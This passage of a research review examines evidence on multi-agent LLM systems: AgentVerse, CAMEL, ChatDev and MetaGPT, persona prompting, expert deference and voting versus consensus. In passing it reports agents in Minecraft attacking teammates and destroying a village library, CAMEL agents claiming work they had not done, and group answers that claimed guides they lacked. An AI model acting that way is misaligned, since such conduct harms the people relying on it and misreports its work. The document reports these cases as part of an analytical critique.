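The preprint by Chen and colleagues reports no tokens, calls or dollars for any benchmark, so a reader cannot tell what resources the gains required. The published prompts do imply a minimum number of calls per answer. With GPT-4 on HumanEval, CoT takes one call, Solo at least four and Group at least seven, before any revision or second iteration.

The comparison between CoT and Solo is therefore unequal, and so is the one between Solo and Group. Chen and colleagues did not test a single model with seven attempts, or a Solo loop with as many calls as the group used. The complete system scored higher than one call, but the table does not show whether a group was a good way to use the extra calls.

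### Ten tasks with tools

AgentVerse's most striking result comes from ten requests that Chen and colleagues wrote, each of which required at least two tools, such as a web search and a code interpreter. Groups of two or three agents completed nine of them, while a single agent using the same ReAct pattern completed three.

In six of its seven failures, the single agent stopped before it had met every requirement. Asked to plan a holiday in Japan, for example, it listed attractions in three cities but left out transport and weather. AgentVerse has an evaluator that can catch such gaps, and the single agent had none. Chen and colleagues ran no Solo condition on these tasks, so the result could come from the division of labour, the evaluator or the extra steps. Three agents with ten steps each can make thirty tool calls in one iteration. On benchmarks with a Solo condition, that condition usually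 accounts for most of the gain.

The builders also wrote the tasks and marked the answers by hand, and some of the marks are generous. One user asked for a comparison of Tesla, Ford and Toyota cars, including price and range. The group's answer states that it could not find the Tesla's price and gives no range for any car, yet it received a tick for prices and counted as complete. Another user wanted weekend home projects with step-by-step guides. The group's answer claims to provide detailed guides but contains none. Without these two passes, the group would still lead seven to three. A strict marker might also take a point from the single agent, because its fitness plan gives a calorie deficit where the user asked for a daily intake.

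The lead is probably too large for marking alone to explain. But the comparison used only ten tasks and the two systems differed in many ways, so it is better evidence for checking an agent's work against the request than for discussion between agents.

Chen and colleagues also watched groups of agents play Minecraft and reported their behaviour rather than scores. Some of it was helpful. When one agent proposed to collect sugar cane while another waited, the second suggested that both collect it. Agents that had finished their work offered to help a slower partner, and one that had wandered off to craft unrelated items returned to the task after the others criticised it. Other behaviour was harmful, including attacking fellow agents and destroying a village library for materials. The paper gives examples of each kind but does not count them, and it does not compare the groups with a single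 player.

### Four other early systems

Four other designs from the same year differ mainly in who talks to whom and what ends the conversation. *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues) has one agent act as a user and another as an assistant. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) and the framework of Hong and colleagues both imitate a software company. Du and colleagues have agents debate without assigning them roles.

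| System | Roles | Agents | Limit | Signal that ends the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL | A user who gives instructions and an assistant who carries them out | 2, plus one that makes the task specific | 40 messages | The user agent writes a fixed end-of-task marker |
| ChatDev | Chief executive, technology chief, programmer, reviewer, tester | 5, talking in pairs | 10 rounds per subtask | Two code changes in a row that alter nothing, or a marker for an agreed solution |
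| MetaGPT | Product manager, architect, project manager, engineer, quality tester | 5, working in sequence | 3 retries of the code | The engineer's tests pass |
| Debate | None | 3 | 2 rounds | None, since the number of rounds is fixed |

None of the four headline results below comes from a comparison with matched compute.

**CAMEL.** A person supplies an idea, such as a trading program, and two roles, such as a stock trader and a Python programmer. One agent turns the idea into a specific task. The trader then gives one instruction at a time, and the programmer answers each with a solution and asks for the next. Li and colleagues needed strict prompts to keep this exchange going. In early trials, the agent receiving instructions sometimes began to give them, repeated them back or promised work without doing it, and some pairs kept thanking each other and saying goodbye. Li and colleagues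 limited conversations to 40 messages to control cost.

On 100 tasks, human voters preferred CAMEL's solution 76.3 per cent of the time and a single GPT-3.5 answer 10.4 per cent, with the rest undecided. CAMEL's agents could exchange up to 40 messages, while GPT-3.5 answered in one call. Li and colleagues also had GPT-4 condense each CAMEL conversation into a final solution, partly so that voters could not recognise it by its format, but they left the GPT-3.5 answer as it was. Voters were therefore comparing text written by GPT-4 with text written by a weaker model, so it is impossible to tell how much of their preference was due to the two roles.

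Du and colleagues got their strongest result for debate on arithmetic expressions such as 12+15×21+0−3×27. One call to GPT-3.5 scored 67.0 per cent, a vote among three separate answers scored 69.0 and debate scored 81.8. Debate used six calls and the vote three, but two extra samples had added only 2 points to the score of a single call, so three more would probably not have closed the gap of nearly 13 points. Reading another agent's working seems to have helped the model find mistakes in its own.

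The evidence from factual questions is thinner. On a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, debate scored 71.1 per cent and a single call 63.9. Du and colleagues left out the comparison with a majority vote for their factual tasks because, they said, separate answers are hard to compare. This is true of the biographies they asked for in another test, but multiple-choice answers are easy to count. They also found that the agents sometimes agreed on a wrong answer and stated it confidently, so agreement at the end of a debate is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

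MetaGPT's agents exchange documents instead of chatting. The product manager writes requirements, the architect turns them into a design with files and interfaces, the project manager divides the design into tasks, the engineer writes the code and the quality tester checks it. All documents go into a shared pool, and each agent reads only those that matter for its role. Hong and colleagues chose fixed formats because free conversation can distort information as it passes between agents.

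With GPT-4, MetaGPT scored 85.9 per cent on HumanEval and 87.7 per cent on MBPP, a set of 427 short Python tasks. Hong and colleagues compare the HumanEval score with the 67 per cent OpenAI published for GPT-4, a gain of about 19 points. The gain is less than 5 points over their own average of 81.2 per cent for one GPT-4 call with code extraction. Letting the engineer run tests and repair the code added 4.2 points on HumanEval, so without it MetaGPT would have scored about 81.7 per cent, half a point above the single call. If both results come from the same version of GPT-4, testing and repair account for nearly all of the gain on this benchmark, and the division into roles for almost none. Short functions may be a poor test of a process meant for whole programs, which need a design before anyone can write the code.

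ChatDev was built to write whole programs, and it divides the work into design, coding and testing. Two agents at a time discuss each subtask, one giving instructions and the other, the assistant, carrying them out. Only the solution they agree on passes to the next phase. The assistant may ask for details before answering, such as the exact name of a missing library, and Qian and colleagues found that this reduced errors in the code.

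They tested ChatDev on a collection of 1,200 software requests, with GPT-3.5 behind every system. Their quality score multiplies three numbers: the share of programs without unfinished placeholders, the share that run, and the similarity between the code and the request as measured by a language model's numerical representations of both. For ChatDev this gives

$$0.5600 \times 0.8800 \times 0.8021 \approx 0.395.$$

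GPT-Engineer, a single agent that writes a whole project in one step, scored 0.142. Most of the difference comes from the share of programs that run, which was 36 per cent for GPT-Engineer against 88 per cent.

ChatDev used about 22,900 tokens per program and GPT-Engineer about 7,200, so the same tokens would buy three attempts by the single agent. If a script kept an attempt that ran, and the attempts were independent, at least one would run in

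$$1 - (1 - 0.3583)^3 \approx 0.74$$

of cases. This is an upper limit, because tasks vary in difficulty and repeated attempts at a hard one tend to fail together. ChatDev's 88 per cent is well above it, which makes this one of the better early results for a multi-agent design. It is not evidence for discussion alone, however, since ChatDev's tester also reads error messages from running the program. When Qian and colleagues stopped the process early, the quality score was 0.251 after the first draft of the code, 0.369 after a step that fills in unfinished parts, 0.372 after the code review and 0.395 after testing. The review, in which one agent criticises and another revises, raised the share of programs that ran from 74 to 81 per cent but left more of them with placeholders, so the overall score barely moved.

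### When builders test each other's systems

Qian and colleagues, who built ChatDev, and Hong and colleagues, who built MetaGPT, each tested the other team's system and found their own clearly better. In the ChatDev paper, MetaGPT had a quality score of 0.152, hardly above the single agent's. In the MetaGPT paper, people rated how well the programs ran on a scale from 1 to 4, giving MetaGPT 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25.

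The two tests differ in ways that could each explain part of the reversal. Qian and colleagues ran everything on GPT-3.5, and MetaGPT's rating on five tasks fell from 3.8 to 2.8 when Hong and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. The ChatDev test scores many requests automatically, while the MetaGPT comparison covers seven tasks, mostly games, from a collection of 70. Both teams found that MetaGPT uses more tokens than ChatDev. Hong and colleagues argue that it is still more efficient because it uses half as many tokens per line of code, but this measure favors longer programs, which are not necessarily better.

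Hong and colleagues ran AgentVerse on the same seven tasks, including a snake game, and gave it the lowest rating, 1 out of 4, on every one. Its builders had shown it producing a working calculator, but a general framework's default settings may suit these tasks badly, since a person has to choose AgentVerse's group size and structure for each kind of problem.

The choice of judge also affects the results. In the ChatDev study, people preferred ChatDev's programs to MetaGPT's in 88 per cent of comparisons, while GPT-4 preferred them in 57 per cent.

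## Experiments on assigned roles and recruited experts

These frameworks were evaluated as whole systems, so their scores do not show what the roles contributed. In most of the systems every agent runs on the same model, so a prompt that calls one copy a chemical engineer gives it no knowledge of chemistry that the other copies lack. The prompt could still help by changing the style of an answer, for instance by drawing out more technical detail, or by dividing the work so that one agent searches while another checks. It could also make the agents err on different questions, so that a reviewer catches what the solver missed.

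Early work rarely separated these effects. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve task performance. Fifteen tested only OpenAI models, and several, including the MetaGPT paper, lacked the no-persona control that later experiments added.

### Expert prompts and the style of an answer

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 1,140 open-ended questions covering 38 expert roles, such as cardiologist and software architect, in six fields. The model answered each question four times: with no role, with a one-line role ("You are an experienced cardiologist"), with the longer role prompt that best matched the question in an automatic search, and with a role prompt that a second model picked from a shortlist. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers from 1 to 5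 on six qualities without knowing which prompt had produced them.

The average score was nearly the same with no role (4.390) as with the picked role (4.382). The picked role raised expertise depth from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55 and accuracy from 4.05 to 4.01. The unweighted mean of the six printed scores is 4.33 in both cases, so the ranking depends on how one weights the qualities.

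The effect varied by field and by type of question. The picked role scored higher than the plain prompt, which had no role, in medicine (4.457 against 4.394) and psychology (4.445 against 4.389), but the plain prompt did best in finance, law, science and technology. The role scored slightly higher on questions that asked for advice (4.403 against 4.376). The plain prompt led by more on questions that asked for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation (4.435 against 4.319). Xiao and colleagues suggest that a role gives a worried patient helpful caution and structure, but mostly adds jargon for a reader who wants a concept explained.

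All of these gaps are small on a five-point scale, and the scores come from one model judging another. The role prompts also produced longer answers, which automatic judges tend to reward, so length may explain part of the gain in depth scores.

A more demanding test is whether describing a particular expert changes what an agent knows or decides. In *MIMEO*, Kassis (2026) gave a coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 one of several descriptions of a real person: a single line, a profile the model wrote from memory, or a file compiled from the person's published work. On short open questions, judges choosing among four names identified the person more often than the 25 per cent expected from guessing, whichever kind of description the agent had. When Kassis added about 7,000 characters of material about the task, the identification rate for the one-line persona fell by 20 points.

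The persona changed the agent's voice but did not measurably improve its judgement. On engineering tasks with planted problems, the agent found 94 to 97 per cent of the problems under every condition, including the one with no persona. That left almost no room for a persona to help, so the test cannot rule out a benefit on harder work.

The knowledge test was more informative. On 20 questions about obscure positions the experts had taken, agents without source material got at most 10 right. An agent that could search the source pages by keyword got 15 to 17, and one given the compiled file got all 20, though Kassis wrote the questions from the same material as the file. Agents given the one-line persona or the profile from memory also named a wrong position on one to four of the questions, depending on the grader, while the plain agent never did. A recruiter also writes its descriptions from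 a model's memory, so its personas may likewise make agents more confident without giving them more knowledge.

### Expert prompts and accuracy

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks with checkable answers, 21,575 questions in all, covering factual knowledge, logic and mathematics. They fixed the sampling so that a model would always choose its most likely next token, which means that any change in an answer came from the prompt. Their main measure is the score with an expert persona minus the score with none:

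$$\text{Adv}(p, T) = M(p, T) - M(\varnothing, T),$$

where $M$ is the model's score on task $T$, $p$ is the persona and $\varnothing$ means no persona.

Expert personas raised scores or made no statistically significant difference on 78 to 100 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of persona. A persona with no effect would also meet this criterion, so the result mainly shows that expert personas seldom do harm. Giving the persona more education or a field closer to the task sometimes raised scores, but often made no consistent difference.

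Irrelevant details did more damage. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave the models one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours and recorded the worst result in each group. The worst of several personas will tend to show a drop in score by chance, so this measure is biased towards finding harm. But some scores fell by almost 30 points, and even the smallest task has 200 questions, so chance cannot explain the largest drops. Added instructions meant to make the models ignore such details worked only for the largest models. This matters for role-based frameworks because a role description often includes a name and some biography.

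Agents that use tools show similar swings in performance. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2025) assigned 23 personas, defined by gender, origin, religion or occupation, to three models on five benchmarks. DeepSeek-V3's score in a card game fell from 71.2 to 45.0 when the prompt described it as a person from Africa. The persona "White" raised DeepSeek-V3's score by 5.8 points but lowered Qwen3's by 23.8. Scores on operating-system and database tasks usually changed by 2 to 5 points.

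Cao and colleagues assigned each persona through a short exchange of messages before the task. The baseline had no such exchange, so some of the drop may come from the extra messages rather than the identity. The household-task scores are all even numbers, which would fit a set of 50 tasks, so a four-point change there may be a difference of only two tasks. The effects of occupation followed no sensible pattern. On household tasks, GPT-4o mini did worst as a labourer, DeepSeek-V3 gained as a doctor, and Qwen3 did best as a student and poorly as a developer.

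Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *MasHost Builds It All* that badly chosen roles often don't hurt performance, which suggests that role descriptions may not supply skill. Their system, MasHost, uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to build a team one agent at a time, choosing each agent's role and which earlier agents it receives messages from. When every agent ran on GPT-4o mini and was given a role unrelated to the problem, the agents still answered well on competition mathematics, grade-school mathematics and short programming tasks.

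Yang and colleagues regard this as a flaw in earlier frameworks, tolerable on simple problems but risky on complex ones. They therefore wrote into each role prompt the kinds of question the role may help with, so that a molecular biologist, for example, answers only biology questions. A simpler reading is that the model already had the ability and the role label changed little. GPT-4o mini handles two of the three benchmarks fairly well, so the result may not extend to work that needs rare knowledge.

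The number of agents mattered more in their tests. On 100 problems each from the grade-school mathematics and programming benchmarks, removing one agent from a team that MasHost had built lowered the score considerably. Adding an agent with a relevant role lowered it slightly, because the extra agent sometimes changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Removing an agent also removes a model call, so the larger drop is evidence that the extra work helps, but not that the role does.

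### Roles as a division of work

Besides naming a speciality, a role can assign an agent different actions from those of the other agents. *ExRole* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tries to learn such roles from records of earlier runs. Three agents work together on a question that needs facts from several documents. They take up to six turns in total, and on each turn an agent either searches or answers. All three run on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

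For the MuSiQue benchmark, ExRole starts from 64 training runs. It summarises each turn in 30 numbers, including how often the agent has searched, whether it has found evidence, and how far the conversation has got. A small network learns to compress these numbers so that they predict the agent's next action, whether it will find evidence later, and how well the team will do. ExRole then groups similar turns and matches each group to one of four templates (Researcher, Coordinator, Verifier or Analyst). People wrote these templates, so the roles are only partly learned. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the model to play the roles, with extra credit for the individual turns that helped.

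Liu and colleagues compared this with a single agent and several kinds of team. The hand-written roles were a planner, a solver and a verifier. The shuffled condition gave the learned roles to the wrong agents. The scores below are the percentage of 200 questions for which the answer exactly matched the reference.

| Condition | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 16.5 | 36.5 | 27.0 |
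| Three agents, no roles | 20.0 | 38.0 | 33.5 |
| Three agents, hand-written roles | 13.0 | 31.5 | 33.0 |
| Three agents, random role prompts | 16.5 | 36.0 | 34.5 |
| Three agents, shuffled learned roles | 8.5 | 42.3 | 33.5 |
| Three agents, learned roles | 31.5 | 49.0 | 30.0 |

The hand-written roles, which are the kind most frameworks would use, did worse on the first two benchmarks than both a team without roles and a single agent. The role instructions may explain some of this. They told the planner to send coordination messages before searching and the verifier to prefer answering over another search once a plausible answer appeared. With only six turns, both rules could leave a team with too little evidence.

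The learned roles beat every control on MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, but their effect was smaller than the lead suggests. In a separate test on MuSiQue, Liu and colleagues trained four versions of the system under the same conditions. The full version scored 30.0, compared with 26.5 without the learned roles, 29.5 without the credit for individual turns, and 29.0 without either. The version with neither feature was one point, or two questions, behind the full system and 9 points above the no-role team in the main comparison. Most of the lead over that team probably comes from other parts of the training. Each version was trained only once, so a gap of a few points could be luck.

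On HotpotQA, where the agents searched all of Wikipedia instead of a small collection, teams with learned roles did worse than every other kind of team.

Assigned roles did change the agents' behaviour. Liu and colleagues tested nine arrangements, moving the roles between agents and between positions in the speaking order. The Researcher searched on 96.6 per cent of its turns, the Analyst on 85.8 and the Verifier on 61.3, and this pattern held whichever agent had each role. Scores were highest when the Verifier went first and the Analyst last. Roles can evidently make copies of one model divide the work, but the division helps only if it suits the task.

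### Whether roles make the agents' errors differ

Suppose that two agents each get a question wrong with probability $e$, and that the correlation between their errors is $\rho$. The chance that both are wrong is

$$e^2 + \rho\, e(1-e).$$

If two agents each have an error rate of $e = 0.2$, both are wrong 20 per cent of the time when they always fail together, 12 per cent when the correlation between their errors is $\rho = 0.5$, and 4 per cent when their errors are independent. A role helps by lowering $\rho$, but it can also raise $e$. If a persona cut $\rho$ from 0.5 to 0.3 but raised $e$ from 0.2 to 0.25, both agents would be wrong 11.9 per cent of the time, almost the same as before, and each agent alone would be worse.

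Researchers have mostly measured the variety of the text that agents write, which is easier to measure. An early study, *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving* (2024), found that groups with personas used a wider range of words than a single model when paraphrasing sentences, by up to 2.7 points on a measure of distinct words. On one paraphrase dataset, however, overlap with the reference answers fell by up to 5.5 points.

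*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) compared systems of one, three, five and ten agents over many rounds, measuring variety of wording and variety of meaning separately. More agents produced more varied wording but did not consistently produce more varied meaning. Removing the agents' memory of the conversation also made the wording more varied, but it reduced the variety of meaning. Two other ways of organising the agents made no meaningful difference. The evidence is weakest for ten agents, with only six runs, which stopped at 30 rounds because of the cost.

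For idea generation, a single model may already supply most of the variety that a group could use. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that, under identical instructions, some single models produced much more varied ideas than others, and average quality stayed high even among the most varied. Later training to make models helpful and agreeable narrowed the range of ideas without a matching gain in quality. The paper concludes that the main problem for a group is preserving the variety one model can already produce, since discussion can destroy it.

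By contrast, *A Persona-Augmented Multi-Agent System for Varied Narrative Generation* (Sillano, Arbore and De Russis, 2026) found that agents with personas wrote more varied stories than a single model, increasing the distance between the stories' embeddings, which represent their meanings, by 0.28. In *Towards Multi-Agent Reasoning Systems for Collaborative Expertise Delegation* (2025), agents with different narrow specialities gave less similar answers than agents in a structured workflow. This second comparison is hard to interpret because agents in a workflow build on each other's output, which naturally makes their answers similar. Variety is also a goal in itself for stories, whereas an answer to a mathematics problem can differ from the others simply because it is wrong.

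### When one agent really does know more

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tests how a group uses a real expert, which role prompts on copies of one model do not. The first experiments give one agent information that the others lack. In one task, taken from research on human teams, four agents rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon, and one agent receives NASA's reasoning about each item. The team discusses the ranking for four rounds and then takes a majority vote. The team's error is the sum of the distances between its rank for each item and NASA's. The agents have no assigned roles and run on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini or a mix of the two.

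In one task run by Pappu and colleagues, the team's error was 79 per cent higher than the expert's when the other agents did not know who the expert was. It was 82 per cent higher when they were told, using prompts tuned to encourage deference. On a similar task about a shipwreck, the figures were 56 and 59 per cent. Naming the expert helped on a task about choosing a student president, but the team's error was still 74 per cent higher than the expert's. Human teams, by contrast, reliably match an expert once they know who it is.

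The transcripts show how teams lost the expert's knowledge. In one Moon discussion, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their spacesuits control temperature. Another agent acknowledged the point but proposed eighth place as a compromise. On the Moon task, teams did worse the more often non-experts offered such compromises (a correlation of 0.55 with the gap) and better the more often they deferred to the expert (−0.44). The gap also widened as teams grew from two to eight agents. The habit of compromising does have one benefit, which is that the result barely changed when Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the group.

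They then built teams from different models and tested them on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. In the table, "At least one correct" is the score a team would get if it adopted a right answer whenever any member had one.

| Benchmark | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best single model | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad exam) | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
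| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 76.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 51.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 28.0 | 36.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 63.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

The paper's headline result is that teams fell short of their best member by 6.3 to 41.1 per cent. The best member is chosen separately for each question, so its score includes lucky guesses and no real model achieves it. Compared with the best single model, the team that did not know which member was the expert answered one or two fewer questions correctly on four benchmarks and about ten fewer on MATH-500. The team that did know beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, but it had an unfair advantage because Pappu and colleagues used the answer key to choose the expert for each question.

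Pappu and colleagues conclude that agents fail mainly at using an expert rather than finding one. The ranking tasks support this, but finding the expert was the larger problem on GPQA, SimpleQA and MATH-500. Telling the team who the expert was gained 7, 9 and 12 points respectively, leaving 5.8, 2.3 and 4 points still to gain.

### What recruitment adds

Chen and colleagues did not test AgentVerse with only the recruiter removed, so their scores don't isolate the effect of recruitment. The closest evidence comes from Luz de Araujo and colleagues, who had a model read each question and describe a single matching expert at one of three levels of detail, such as an expert in history, in ancient history or in Minoan civilisation. With the middle level, Llama-3.1-70B improved on 10 of 27 tasks and got significantly worse on none. With the most specific level, Gemma-2-27B got worse on six tasks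 and better on three. Very specific expert descriptions can therefore lower performance, and the benefit depends on the model.

Choosing the role carefully makes little difference either. In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, the role that a second model picked scored 0.033 points higher than the closest automatic match on the five-point scale, but only 0.009 higher than the one-line role and no higher than having no role.

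Yang and colleagues also tested AutoAgents, which, like AgentVerse, generates a team for each question. It averaged 69.0 per cent across six benchmarks, compared with 68.9 for one plain call to the same model. MasHost averaged 74.2, but it had training that AutoAgents lacked and learned the connections between agents as well as the roles.

Recruiting experts can make answers sound more specialised and cover more professional concerns, which is useful in advice such as AgentVerse's plan for a hydrogen station. It may also help when the recruiter gives agents different actions, tools or documents, because these change what an agent can find out. The experiments give little evidence that recruitment improves accuracy on questions that every copy of the model can already read in full.

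## Experiments on group size, number of rounds and how the group decides

The designer of a framework must also choose how many agents take part, how long they discuss and how to combine their answers. Chen and colleagues, for example, set AgentVerse's group sizes by hand for each task. Most comparisons between frameworks change several of these choices at once, so a difference in scores could come from any of them.

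*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) changed only the rule by which the group decides. For each question, a model wrote three expert personas, and three copies of Llama 3, with either 8 billion (8B) or 70 billion (70B) parameters, discussed the question in those roles. Three of the tests mainly need knowledge: MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, and the graduate science questions of GPQA. The other three mainly need reasoning: StrategyQA, whose questions take several unstated steps, the long murder mysteries of MuSR, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. Each test supplied 152 to 375 questions, and every condition ran three times.

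### Seven ways to reach a decision

Three of the seven protocols use consensus. The first agent proposes a solution, and each later agent states whether it agrees with the previous message and, if it wishes, offers an improvement. The discussion ends when more than 50 per cent of the agents agree under majority consensus, more than 66 per cent under supermajority consensus, and all of them under unanimity consensus.

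The other four use voting. The agents must discuss for three rounds before each one writes a final answer, and then they all vote on the list of answers:

- In simple voting, each agent has one vote, which it can give to its own answer.
- In ranked voting, each agent orders the answers from best to worst, and the answer with the best combined rank wins.
- In cumulative voting, each agent divides points among the answers. The description of the method allows 25 points, but the printed prompt allows 10.
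- In approval voting, each agent approves as many answers as it likes, and the answer with the most approvals wins.

After a tie, the agents discuss for another round and vote again, up to a limit of five rounds. With approval voting, 59 per cent of discussions on MMLU still ended without a decision, because the agents tended to approve every answer. Simple voting settled 99 per cent of the same questions at the first vote. Kaesberg and colleagues therefore left approval voting out of their average scores for voting.

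With three agents, majority and supermajority consensus should be the same rule, since two agents (67 per cent) are enough for either. They took almost the same number of rounds on MMLU, but their scores differed by as much as 3.5 points with the 8B model (on StrategyQA) and 3.9 points with the 70B model (on SQuAD). Gaps of this size between other protocols could therefore also be due to chance.

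Consensus took 1.42 rounds on average and voting took 3.38. Most of that difference comes from the design, which allowed no vote before the third round. The voting figure also includes approval voting; the other three voting protocols averaged about 3.06 rounds on MMLU. Under majority consensus, 80 per cent of MMLU discussions ended in the first round, which suggests that the group often endorsed the first agent's draft.

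Three agents that discuss for three rounds and then vote make roughly 15 calls, nine for messages, three to extract their final answers and three to vote. A consensus discussion of 1.42 rounds needs about five, four for messages and one for extraction. These counts leave out the calls that write the personas. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024), the master's thesis that describes the same experiments in more detail, reports similar ratios for running time. Voting took roughly 15 times as long as one chain-of-thought call and consensus roughly five times, although these times include waiting in a queue. Comparisons of voting with consensus are therefore also comparisons of more computation with less.

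### Where voting's lead comes from

In Kaesberg and colleagues' main result, consensus scored 2.8 points higher than voting on knowledge tasks, and voting scored 13.2 points higher than consensus on reasoning tasks. Each figure is an average over three tasks with the 8B model. The table gives the averages for each task and adds a set of hard mathematics problems that appears only in the thesis. The SQuAD row shows F1 scores, which give partial credit, and the other rows show the percentage of correct answers.

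| Task | 8B, one call | 8B, voting | 8B, consensus | 70B, one call | 70B, voting | 70B, consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 | 60.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 68.0 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
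| MuSR | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 |
| Hard mathematics | 8.7 | 8.4 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 12.0 | 23.2 |

Voting's 13.2-point lead with the 8B model is the mean of its leads on SQuAD (13.1), StrategyQA (0.2) and MuSR (26.4). The MuSR figure is unreliable. Kaesberg warns that the 8B model had trouble following the prompt on this task, both alone and under the consensus protocols. Under voting, every agent writes a final answer in a separate step, which may have corrected the format. With the 70B model, which followed the prompt, consensus scored 1.3 points higher than voting on the same task. Without MuSR, voting's lead with the 8B model falls to 6.7 points.

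The gap between voting and consensus on SQuAD appears with both models and is probably real. Voting did much better when the passage contained the answer, and consensus did better when it did not. This would happen if consensus groups declared more questions unanswerable, which lowers the score whenever the passage contains the answer. Consensus also scored more than 10 points below a single call on this test, so voting leads mostly because consensus did badly.

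With the 70B model, voting led by 4.4 points on the three reasoning tasks, entirely because of SQuAD. The thesis also counts the mathematics problems as a reasoning task, which reduces the lead to 0.5 points. Voting groups solved less than half as many of these problems as a single call, and Kaesberg does not explain why. Possible reasons are that three compulsory rounds give a group more chances to abandon a right answer, and that the printed voting prompts require agents to reply with only their choice, which leaves no room to check the working.

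Consensus has a smaller and less certain lead on knowledge tasks. The lead falls from 2.8 points with the 8B model to 0.7 with the 70B model, and both figures are smaller than the gaps between the two consensus rules that should be identical. However, consensus got these scores with about a third of the compute.

Neither family of protocols helped the stronger model much. Testing seven protocols against a single chain-of-thought call on the six published tasks gives 42 comparisons per model. The group scored higher in 28 of them with the 8B model and in nine with the 70B model, and most of those nine were on StrategyQA.

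Kaesberg also tested an eighth protocol, in which a new agent without a persona reads the three final answers and writes its own. With the 70B model, this judge had the best score of any method on StrategyQA (82.9). On the mathematics problems it scored 19.2, which was better than voting but worse than a single call to the model.

Changing the information available to voters had no clear effect on average scores, which stayed within one standard deviation of each other. Kaesberg tried telling voters who had proposed each answer, giving them confidence scores, adding text from Wikipedia and showing them the whole discussion.

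### Larger and smaller models

*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared two protocols and found that the better one depends on the model. The test set was 264 yes-or-no questions from three years of a competition, each asking whether an article of the Japanese Civil Code supports a given statement. Three agents with generated personas either sought a unanimous answer, falling back on a two-thirds majority at the round limit, or discussed for a fixed number of rounds and then held a ranked vote. Scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over the three years.

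| Model | One call | Vote of three samples | Consensus | Ranked voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2 | 90.0 | 88.6 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9 | 80.7 | 88.5 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6 | 83.0 | 87.2 | 89.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9 | 73.1 | 64.5 | 68.5 |

Consensus beat voting by 3 to 4 points on the two larger models, but voting beat consensus by 2 to 4 points on the two smaller ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that larger models can find errors in each other's arguments, whereas smaller ones tend to adopt whatever the first agent proposed. Voting protects against this by keeping the agents' answers separate for longer.

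The pattern is plausible, but it rests on four models and one task, and a gap of 3.5 points is only about nine questions. It also holds only partly in Kaesberg's experiments, where the 70B model did better under consensus on mathematics, as Nguyen and colleagues would predict, but much worse on SQuAD.

The table is more informative about whether to hold a discussion at all. Discussion raised scores by 4 to 8 points over a single call on two of the models, did not improve the strongest model's score, and lowered the weakest model's. The vote of three samples was a weak baseline because Nguyen and colleagues set the sampling temperature to 0.1, which makes a model give nearly the same answer each time.

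Voting also helps users spot unreliable answers, an advantage that a score doesn't capture. With mid-sized models, unanimous votes were right about 70 per cent of the time. Split votes, which made up about a quarter of the questions, were right 48 per cent of the time, no better than chance on a yes-or-no question. A user could send the split cases to a person. Consensus protocols remove this warning because the agents keep talking until they agree.

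### Adding agents

Kaesberg and colleagues tested groups of one to ten agents on StrategyQA, with simple voting and three rounds of discussion. Accuracy rose slightly as the group grew. They chose StrategyQA because discussion had already helped there, so the trend may not hold on other tasks. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar modest rise from two to five agents on the legal questions.

In other studies the rise is uneven. In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran debates among two to six copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 competition mathematics problems. In order of group size, the scores were 53.4, 55.8, 53.4, 57.0 and 56.6 per cent, so four agents did no better than two. On a test that combines pictures with mathematics, another model scored 66.6 with two agents, 66.4 with five and 70.2 with six.

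Larger groups sometimes did worse. In *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026), which tested three to ten agents, accuracy generally rose with group size but fell for a small model specialised in mathematics, whose outputs grew too long for it to reason properly. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), debate accuracy on two datasets was 67 and 66 per cent with three agents, 62 and 60 with five, and 66 and 63 with seven. The larger groups also contained additional models, so size was not the only difference.

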